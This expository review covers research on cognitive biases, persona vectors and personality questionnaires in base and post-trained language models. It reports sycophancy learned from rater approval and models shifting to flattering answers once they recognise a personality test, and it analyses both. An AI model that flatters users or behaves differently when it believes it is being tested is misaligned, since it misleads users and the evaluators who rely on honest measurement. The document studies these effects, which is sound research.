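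### Why instruction tuning can still raise the scores

*Instructed to Bias* (2024), published a year earlier by Itzhak, Stanovsky and their colleagues, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that instruction-tuned models often showed stronger biases than their base models. The newer paper contains similar examples. T5's belief bias on valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after the original instruction tuning, and OLMo's belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. But OLMo's certainty effect, the preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one of higher value, went from 0.00 to −0.13, so tuning does not always move a model toward the human bias.

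The two papers are compatible because one measures how large the biases are and the other compares which models have similar biases. Instruction tuning could greatly increase the bias scores while the base model determines which scores increase. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out.

Base models might look unbiased simply because they are guessing. On MMLU, which offers four answers per question, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%, about what they would get by chance. A model that guesses will have a bias score near zero, as Malberg's random program did. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer the question, and any bias can then show up in its answers. If so, the rise in measured bias is evidence that the model has learned to take the test, but it doesn't show where the bias came from.

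### Predicting what participants did

One way around this problem is to give a model the record of an experiment and measure the probability it assigns to what the participant did next. This suits base models, which are trained to continue text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, including people from the Moral Machine experiment and from Cheung and colleagues' study of omission bias.

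In one experiment, participants press E if a word exists in English and R if it does not. One participant was shown "seaplane" and pressed R, and the model's task is to predict this mistake. The penalty is the pretraining loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's response. A model that gave R a probability of 0.3 gets a penalty of 1.20, while a model that gave nearly all the probability to the correct answer and only 0.02 to R gets 3.91.

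Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions on data from participants set aside for testing. For each experiment, they calculated an effect size, Cohen's d, by dividing the difference in average penalty by the spread of the penalties, and then averaged the results over experiments. Post-training made the predictions worse by 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that developers had also trained to process images.

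These effects are small by the standards of psychology, where a d of 0.2 is conventionally called small. If the penalties followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen penalty from the base model is lower than one from the instruction-tuned model about 53% of the time. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The paper's title is accurate about the direction of the change, but a reader could easily imagine a larger one.

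The gap between Qwen's base and instruction-tuned models in predicting people has grown with each version, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so pretraining was improving the predictions while post-training was making them worse.

Post-trained models are often more confident, but overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for the loss. If 70% of participants choose an option, a model that gives it a 95% probability gets a higher average penalty than one that gives it 70%. Both models favour the same option, though, so they should guess participants' choices correctly equally often. Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models guessed correctly less often.

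The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the shortcuts people use when they reason, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, but the score does not show it directly, because a model can fit people worse either by making fewer of their mistakes or by making mistakes that people don't make. An example of the second is that the chatbots Cheung and colleagues tested had a stronger omission bias than people.

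### Personas and Centaur

Researchers who want human-like answers often tell a model whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by placing a short interview before the transcript. The interview gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes a clinical diagnosis or questionnaire results. Adding it made almost no difference, with effects from −0.02 to 0.02, and did not help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

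Personas may still help a model reproduce a group's average answers, as earlier studies have reported. Improving predictions about individuals is also harder for a persona, because the transcript already contains the participant's earlier choices. After fifty rounds of a gambling task, those choices are much better evidence of how cautious someone is than their age. A fairer test of what a persona adds might use only the first response in each session.

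Post-training does not always make a model worse at predicting people's responses. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the responses in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did (average d = 0.28, standard error = 0.10). The true effect could be much smaller or larger, but the usual decline seems to come from what developers train models to do rather than from additional training itself.

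### Where post-trained models predict people better

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. For each game, they checked which model's predictions correlated better with the decisions. The base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, and still won by about five to one when both models received the prompt in the same format.

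The post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons in single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Within the bargaining game, too, post-trained models did better in the first round, but base models did better in almost every pair from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people should act and how they do act. In a single round, people stay fairly close to what game theory recommends. Over several rounds they retaliate, bluff and build reputations, and post-training makes models expect too little of this.

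Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice and economic games, which seems to conflict with these results. Differences in how the studies measure fit may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that 60%, 50% and 40% of people choose the gamble in three problems, and a model predicts 90%, 50% and 10%. The correlation is perfect. But under a likelihood measure, the model's average penalty in the first problem is 0.98, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%. An overconfident model can therefore score well on correlation but badly on likelihood. Psych-201 also shows the model a participant's earlier responses, so many of its tasks may resemble the later rounds of a game more than a single decision.

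### Biases that come from raters

Shapira and colleagues attribute their results to training on human approval. In learning from human feedback, developers typically train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as a reward. They also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. The best solution to this problem is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

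where r is the reward for an answer and β controls how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose a user says that the Rio Grande is 5,000 miles long. Before this training, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If raters like agreement enough to make its reward one point higher, and β is 0.5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model now agrees 76% of the time. A moderate preference among raters has turned a minority answer into the usual one.

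Raters seem to prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed a large set of human comparisons between answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also found that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a mistaken belief over a correct one.

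Human feedback passes biases to a model in a different way from training on text. A model that copies text reproduces writers' errors, whereas raters who like to hear that they are right train a model to agree with people. The raters' bias and the model's behaviour are related but not the same, so a test of whether the model shares people's confirmation bias might miss the problem completely.

Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar. Psychologists have long known that people tend to prefer things that are easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues compared answers that people had judged equally correct and found that raters scored answers higher when a base model assigned them a higher probability. Training on such ratings favours typical answers even when less typical ones are just as good.

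Post-training seems to make a chatbot's writing less like human writing. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from news articles, essays, fiction and other texts. They then searched the continuations for strings of words that also appeared in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of text, the human continuations overlapped most with the collection, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models'. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'.

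The two findings are compatible because people mix usual and unusual choices when they write. A writer who picks the most common phrase 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of doing so ten times in a row. A model that always picks the most common phrase will therefore produce text unlike what people write, even though each phrase is familiar. This is only a possible explanation, since Anand and colleagues compared finished models and did not test the effect of raters separately.

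Most of the post-trained models in Shapira's study had also gone through both instruction tuning and training on preferences, so the results can't show which kind of training changed the predictions. A cleaner experiment would start from one instruction-tuned model and train copies of it on ratings from different groups, such as raters who had to check each answer against a reference work and raters who did not.

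### Similarity, error and fit

The results in this section seem to conflict on whether post-training matters, mostly because the studies measure different things. The swap experiment measures how similar models' bias patterns are to each other, *Instructed to Bias* measures how far models are from a norm, and Psych-201 measures how well models fit human answers. All three results can hold at once, as the table of invented scores for two biases shows. The norm is a score of 0 on both biases, and the last two columns give straight-line distances.

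| | Anchoring | Framing | Distance from the norm | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Model A, base | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Model A, first instruction data | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Model A, second instruction data | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Model B, base | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Model B, first instruction data | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

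The two tuned versions of model A are 0.10 apart, while models A and B are 0.58 apart when tuned on the same data, so the models cluster by pretraining. Tuning makes A much more biased and B less biased, but every tuned model is further from people than its base model.

Which measure matters depends on what the model is for. A psychologist testing an experiment on a model before recruiting participants needs one that fits human answers, including the wrong ones. A patient asking about the risks of an operation is better off with a model whose answers differ from human ones where people tend to misjudge those risks, provided it doesn't make worse mistakes of its own.

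## Looking inside the network for biases and traits

The experiments described so far compare a model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to them. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes.

### Activations, patching and steering

Language models process text in layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while feed-forward networks process each token separately, and both add their results to that token's list. Activations depend on the prompt, while the model's parameters stay the same after training.

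Activation patching tests whether an activation contributes to a bias or only differs between biased and unbiased answers. Suppose a model estimates that the Rio Grande is 2,000 miles long when the prompt contains no number, and 3,000 miles when the prompt mentions 5,000. A researcher saves the activations from both runs, then repeats the first run, replacing some of its activations with those from the second. If the estimate rises to 2,800, the substituted activations are enough to produce 80% of the effect. If it stays at 2,000, they have no effect on their own, even if they differed greatly between the runs.

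Steering changes activations in a chosen direction. The researcher averages the activations from two sets of texts, such as rude and polite answers, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction v, and the program adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations and α for the strength of the push. If a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in rude answers and (1, 2) in polite ones, v would be (2, −1). Adding half of v (α = 0.5) to the polite average gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the rude average. A negative α pushes the activations away from rudeness.

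### The pathways that carry an anchor

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* applies a form of patching to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 100 estimation questions had nine answer options and followed a sentence about a slot machine. For one question, whose answer was 27 days, the machine stopped on 15 or 49. In the control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number.

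They measured the effect with

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities, so m is the logarithm of the odds between the two options. High anchors lowered m by an average of 2.29 in the base version of Qwen, which cuts the odds in favour of the correct answer by a factor of about ten. In the base version of Llama the drop was 0.31, a factor of 1.4.

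A model has too many pathways between components to patch each one separately. The researchers estimated each pathway's importance from how much the anchor changed it and how sensitive m was to that change. They then kept the top-ranked pathways at their control values and set everything else to its values from the anchored run. If m is 3 without the anchor, 1 with it, and 2.6 when these pathways keep their control values, the pathways account for (2.6 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 80%, of the effect.

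The table gives this share when the researchers shielded the top 5% of pathways. For the last two columns, they shielded pathways they had identified with the opposite anchor or in the other version of the same model.

| Model | Anchor | Own pathways | From the opposite anchor | From the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, base | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
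| Qwen, tuned | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, tuned | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama, tuned | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Llama, tuned | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

A random 5% of pathways recovered almost nothing, so the ranking did find pathways that matter. A value above 1 means that the model favoured the correct answer more than it did without any anchor. The paper's headline figures are higher, between 0.92 and 0.97, but they average over selections of every size up to the whole network.

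Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top pathways, and pathways from one usually worked for the other. Pathways transferred less reliably between the base and instruction-tuned versions, especially for low anchors. Instruction tuning therefore seems to alter the existing pathways for the anchor's influence without replacing them, which fits the earlier evidence that pretraining matters more for the pattern of biases.

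It is less clear whether these pathways would matter for other prompts. Every prompt used the slot-machine sentence and multiple-choice options, and the anchor was always one of the options. A model that favours a number it has already seen would produce much the same shift without estimating days or miles. The correlation between m and the overall shift in the tuned Llama's answers to high anchors was also only 0.18.

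An earlier study, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), placed anchoring in the first half of the network by patching activations in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions. In questions that first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, the activations for the anchor and for the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and the model's own reply to that first question hardly mattered.

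The newer study agrees for Llama, whose important pathways mostly start early, but Qwen's start in the middle and later layers, so the early location may be specific to Llama. Even in Llama, "shallow" could be misleading. If attention heads have copied the anchor to later tokens by the middle of the network, overwriting it at its original position after that won't remove its influence, because the copy can still affect the answer.

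### Reading a bias and suppressing it

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to four families of bias in two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The families were judgement biases, taken from Malberg's battery; information-processing biases, such as choices that depend on presentation order; social stereotypes; and response biases, such as favouring the first option.

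The researchers trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations and use it to sort prompts into two classes. The first probes were over 99% accurate, but only because one class of prompts contained an instruction to avoid bias and the other did not. The researchers then put guidance in both classes. For response bias, one version advised that options listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other that order does not reliably indicate quality. They also subtracted the directions the probes learned from the activations to see whether bias would fall.

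| Family | Probe accuracy | Fall in bias score | Change in Qwen's other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 99.8% | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 98.2% | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
| Social | 93.9% | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response | 99.2% | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

The last column is the average change on 25 tests of subjects such as medicine and reasoning. Llama lost less than one point on average.

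The probe results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the two prompts still contain opposite advice. A probe can succeed by detecting the advice, whether or not the model follows it. A better test would give a model many questions with the same advice and use its activations to predict which answers will be biased.

Steering has a similar problem, because random directions reduced bias almost as much as the learned ones, which did better by only 1.6%. A direction from one family also worked about as well on the others. So the reductions are poor evidence that a particular direction represents a particular bias. General disruption might explain some of the reductions in Qwen, where judgement steering seriously damaged the model's abilities, but Llama kept its abilities.

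Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found that probes trained on one model performed at chance on the other, and concluded that the representations are specific to each model. But there is no reason to expect separately trained models to store the same information in the same positions, so a direct comparison of activations could fail even if Llama and Qwen worked identically.

### Character traits as directions

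Anthropic's research on persona vectors applies steering to character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by contrasting prompts that encouraged each trait with prompts that suppressed it. The directions predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and adding or subtracting them could produce or reduce such changes.

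The method needs little more than a description of the trait. Researchers might ask the model what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be harmless. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100 and discards those that do not fit the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the remaining answers under each instruction.

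Most of these studies also use a model to judge whether steering worked, so a change in tone may be mistaken for a change in character. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, recorded the model's decisions as well. They extracted an altruism vector from Qwen2.5-7B and had the model divide $100 with another player who had no say. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The vector came from moral dilemmas about topics such as charity and helping coworkers, so its effect on this game is good evidence of a fairly general disposition.

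Steering towards forgiveness, however, made the model's language more forgiving but its choices less so in a game where the other player had previously betrayed its trust. Its responses mentioned rebuilding confidence, but it sent only about $30. Strong steering against altruism also unexpectedly increased some offers. Selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations, even though the words are opposites in English.

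Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two models. They called a trait steerable if the model showed little of it by default and adding its vector raised the score by at least about 10 points out of 100. Twenty-eight traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others already scored 70 or more without steering, including all nine traits related to completing tasks, such as being goal-oriented. A high starting score leaves little room for a rise, so failing this test does not show that those traits lack a direction. Subtracting their vectors would have been more informative.

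A direction in a network's activations that reveals a trait may work poorly for changing it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used descriptions of 406 fictional characters to derive directions for the Big Five, the broad traits that many personality tests measure. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), these directions worked well as probes but less well for steering, and another study found that directions for the five traits overlap. If the directions for extraversion and agreeableness overlap, steering one trait will also change the other.

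Steering can change a trait without a direction specific to that trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) finds that vectors for general roles can reduce sycophancy about as well as a vector made for that purpose. A model may therefore flatter users less because it has moved away from its usual character, rather than because of a change specific to sycophancy.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and found the direction in which their activations varied most. Fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards were at one end, and roles like consultant and reviewer were at the other, close to the default assistant. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end made it more likely to identify as someone else. A model's position along this direction also predicted when it would behave uncharacteristically during a conversation, which often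 happened with emotionally vulnerable users. These results support the persona selection model, in which post-training brings out one of many characters.

### Where the directions come from

The persona selection model implies that the directions should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in a base model. However, they had that model process answers written by the tuned version, so the shared text may explain some of the similarity.

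Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided this problem by describing a character called Alex and letting base models continue the text, rather than giving them instructions. In OLMo-3-7B, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so the directions changed considerably. Humour was barely steerable by the end of pretraining. Later preference training weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors.

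People who rate chatbot answers therefore can't have created these directions, although their ratings may affect how strongly the assistant shows a trait. It is still unclear which texts created them. Villains in novels, insults on forums and news about crime could all contribute, and testing this would require pretraining models on different selections of text. A direction for malice also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has inherited malice, because a model has to distinguish villains from heroes to predict fiction well.

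Finding a pathway that carries an anchor to the answer does not show that the model learned anchoring from people, because any system whose answer depends on an irrelevant number must carry that number's influence somehow, even if it was never trained on human text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the biases they found to patterns in the training data because several models share those biases, but they did not vary the data. Applying the same patching method to Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1930, could at least show whether it uses similar pathways.

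Comparing the mechanism with the human one is harder, partly because psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring in people. One explanation is that people start near the anchor and adjust their estimate too little. Another is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so that 5,000 miles makes people think of very long rivers. The pathways found so far are compatible with both. If a model worked in the first way, its provisional estimate might start near the anchor and move away over successive layers. If it worked in the second way, the anchor should strengthen the activations for facts about long rivers. But even a clear result would explain only the model's anchoring, because researchers can't transfer a person's thoughts from one version of the question to the other, as they can with a model's activations.

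## Personality questionnaires answered by models

Recording activations requires access to a model's parameters, so most researchers who study a model's personality ask it to fill in a questionnaire instead. The questionnaire usually measures the Big Five: openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and cope badly with stress).

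### How to give a model a questionnaire

*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical format. The prompt contains a statement such as "You make friends easily" and asks how accurately it describes the model, with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". "Very accurate" scores 5, or 1 for a reverse-keyed item such as "You prefer to be alone", and the extraversion score is the average over all the extraversion items.

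Researchers have to decide whether to put all the items into one prompt or start a new conversation for each. In a single prompt, earlier items can influence later answers, as they can for people. Separate conversations prevent this, but the model then answers each item without access to the earlier ones, whereas a person taking the test remembers them.

Researchers have to decide how to read a model's answer to a questionnaire item. They can let the model write it, or look up the probability the model gives to each option. Suppose it gives 5 a probability of 0.40, 4 a probability of 0.35 and 3 a probability of 0.25. The most likely answer is 5, the average is 4.15, and a written answer at a sampling temperature of 1 could be 3, 4 or 5. Three researchers using different methods could therefore correctly report different scores for the same model.

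### Evidence that the scores mean something

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the strongest case for these tests in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), published in a peer-reviewed version as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025). They gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, along with 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. They presented each item in a separate prompt and counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

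The researchers varied the prompt to get respondents who differed from one another. Each prompt contained one of 50 short biographies, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli. Combining the biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

The researchers first checked whether items about the same trait rise and fall together. A common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha:

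α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the two variances are equal and alpha is 0. If all the items move in step, alpha is 1. For the base model PaLM 62B, alpha lay between −0.55 and 0.67. For Flan-PaLM 62B, its instruction-tuned version, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

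They then compared the two inventories. Extraversion on one should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and much less with a different trait such as agreeableness. They required the first kind of correlation to exceed the second by at least 0.40 on average.

| Model | Same trait, average correlation | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
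| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All six base models failed. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five reached the required gap: Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, a variant of Flan-PaLM 62B trained on more data, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. These models also did well on the related tests. For instance, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement, and the two are also positively correlated in people.

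GPT-3.5's two inventories agreed well on each trait, with an average correlation of 0.84, but different traits also had an average correlation of 0.56 (calculated from the reported difference between the two averages). Even for Flan-PaLM 540B, the correlation between different traits averaged 0.39, although the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. One possible reason is that some prompts make the simulated person more pleasant in every respect. Factor analysis can test this more directly.

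These statistics depend entirely on differences between prompts. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.90 means that prompts that produced high extraversion on one inventory also produced it on the other. This is good evidence that a capable model can maintain a character across two questionnaires. It reveals little about GPT-4o's default persona, the one most users encounter, because that persona would count as only one respondent.

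### Setting the traits and reading the posts

Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to set the models' traits. They used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models, the scores followed the requested level closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, the typical score rose by 3.67 of a possible 4 points in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct.

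Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. When the prompt for Flan-PaLM 8B described only agreeableness, the model's median agreeableness score rose from 2.37 at the lowest prompted level to 4.12 at the highest. When the prompt described all five traits, the score rose from 2.88 to 3.52.

So far, the study had only compared questionnaires with other questionnaires, which might agree simply because they use the same method. The researchers therefore had four models write social media posts under the same personality descriptions and used a separate program to estimate personality from the text. Prompts for very low neuroticism produced posts full of words like "happy" and "relaxing", while those for very high neuroticism produced "hate" and "depressed". Questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the estimates from the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier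 research on people.

I don't think the higher figure shows that the tests work better on models than on people. A prompt that describes someone as extremely nervous affects both the questionnaire and the posts, and the study deliberately included extreme characters, which raises correlations. People who take a personality test have no such description to follow, and most score near the middle of the scale. The result does show that the persona affects the posts as well as the questionnaire answers, but not whether it affects what a model does, as opposed to what it writes about itself.

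In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a statement from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to validate AI evaluations and argues that rules about AI personality are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring.

### Values and beliefs as well as personality

In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) propose using questionnaires designed for people to study a much wider range of characteristics in models. They reason, in line with the copying account, that a model may pick up personalities, values and prejudices from its training text and apply them when, for example, it screens job applications. A questionnaire could reveal these characteristics in a standard form before the model causes harm.

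One study gave psychological questionnaires to older open models related to BERT, which classify text rather than hold conversations. For each item, the model estimated how well each answer option followed from the statement. Most models had unremarkable Big Five profiles. On a questionnaire about moral values, however, they put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. On a questionnaire about personal values, one model scored noticeably higher on achievement in the version with "he" than in the version with "she".

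Pellert and colleagues call their talk of traits largely metaphorical and say that several of their assumptions are untested, including the assumption that a classifier's probabilities correspond to degrees of agreement. Song and colleagues had already objected to an earlier study with a similar method because nobody had shown this correspondence.

### Answers that make a good impression

People often describe themselves in a flattering way on questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Some tests try to detect it with statements so favorable that they are unlikely to be true. Malberg and colleagues quote one from 1960: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake".

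In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many of 100 Big Five items they put into each prompt and found that models, like people, skew their answers toward what is socially desirable. With 20 items per prompt instead of one, GPT-4's agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The other three traits also moved in the desirable direction. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th.

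All eight models shifted, but by very different amounts. When given ten items instead of one, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98 and Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, but Llama 2 by only 0.18. Rewording the items, shuffling them or changing the temperature made little difference. Reversing all the items reduced GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54, so a tendency to agree can explain at most part of the shift.

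Salecha and colleagues suggest that models change their answers when the prompt reveals that it is a personality test. Given five questionnaire items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. When GPT-4 was told that it was taking a Big Five test, a single item shifted its answers about as much as five items did when it was not told.

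The announcement is good evidence for this explanation, but GPT-4 may instead have been noncommittal about isolated statements and started to answer as the helpful assistant once it had a whole questionnaire to complete. With one item per prompt, its averages were between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the 3.00 that a model would get by always giving the neutral answer. Counting the neutral answers at each prompt length would help to distinguish the two explanations. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether the bias comes from human writing or from training that rewards agreeable answers.

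There is evidence of a related effect in models from 2025. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested three models each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers calculated

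d = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

across the 50 characters. If agreeableness rose by 0.6 on average and the standard deviation of the rises was 0.4, d would be 1.5. With ordinary rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction, by amounts similar to those in people who follow such instructions.

The result of Okada and colleagues does not replicate that of Salecha and colleagues, because Okada and colleagues instructed models to give flattering answers, whereas GPT-4 had no such instruction, and they did not vary the number of items. *GenPT* (2026) comes closer, since it changed only the setting described in the prompt. Framing a questionnaire as part of a job interview or a confidential counselling session shifted answers to personality items slightly. Answers to questions about suicidal thoughts shifted strongly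 towards healthy ones, although confidential counselling tends to make people disclose more distress.

Okada and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias. They paired statements about different traits that were almost equally flattering, and asked which was more accurate and by how much. A model that has to compare "I work hard" with "I have a vivid imagination" can't look good by agreeing with both. With 30 such pairs, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the characters' intended profiles somewhat less well, perhaps because 30 comparisons give less information than 60 separate ratings.

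### Wording, order and answer format

A more basic problem is that the scores can depend on the order of the answer options. Song and colleagues gave base models with between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters the same items with the options in the original and the reverse order. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.60 for neuroticism with one order and 2.38 with the other. With the options in the original order, it chose "very accurate" for 98.9% of all items, regardless of their content.

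Reverse-keyed items hide this problem in the averages. If 65% of the neuroticism items are positively keyed, a model that always answers "very accurate" scores 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.60, and one that always answers "very inaccurate" scores 2.40. GPT-NeoX got almost exactly these scores. Its openness score in the original order was 3.38, close to the human average of 3.44, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the questions still seemed to have a normal personality.

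Post-trained models are sensitive to the format too. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and seven small open models, nearly all of them post-trained. They compared the two human inventories with TRAIT, their own test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations, such as whether to invite friends on a walk you take to clear your mind. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed with the format and the percentage of questions the models refused to answer in their own words.

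| | BFI | IPIP-NEO | TRAIT (Big Five part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different instructions | 37.2 | 44.5 | 31.6 |
| Different option order | 62.0 | 62.3 | 33.5 |
| Reworded items | 22.9 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Refusals | 53.9 | 49.5 | 3.1 |

Asking about situations almost eliminated refusals and reduced the effect of option order, but it did not make the models less sensitive to rewording. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also describes notable inconsistencies between versions of the same test in different languages.

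The usual reply is that larger models answer more consistently. The results of Serapio-García and colleagues support this, as does a study described in the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), which tested response stability across 2,500 combinations of instructions, wording, language, labels and order, and reports that reliability improves with size. In *MindShift* (2025), Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues obtained alphas of around 0.8 for most models on the MMPI, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements. Using the MMPI's built-in checks for careless answering, they excluded one small model that had answered "true" 96% of the time.

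In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) found that larger models' personality scores were only somewhat more stable. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models ranging from 1 to 685 billion parameters. Changing the order of the questions could shift the scores considerably, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Letting a model reason first or see its earlier answers sometimes made it less consistent.

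High reliability and unstable scores are compatible, because reliability depends on how much the respondents differ:

reliability = B² / (B² + N²)

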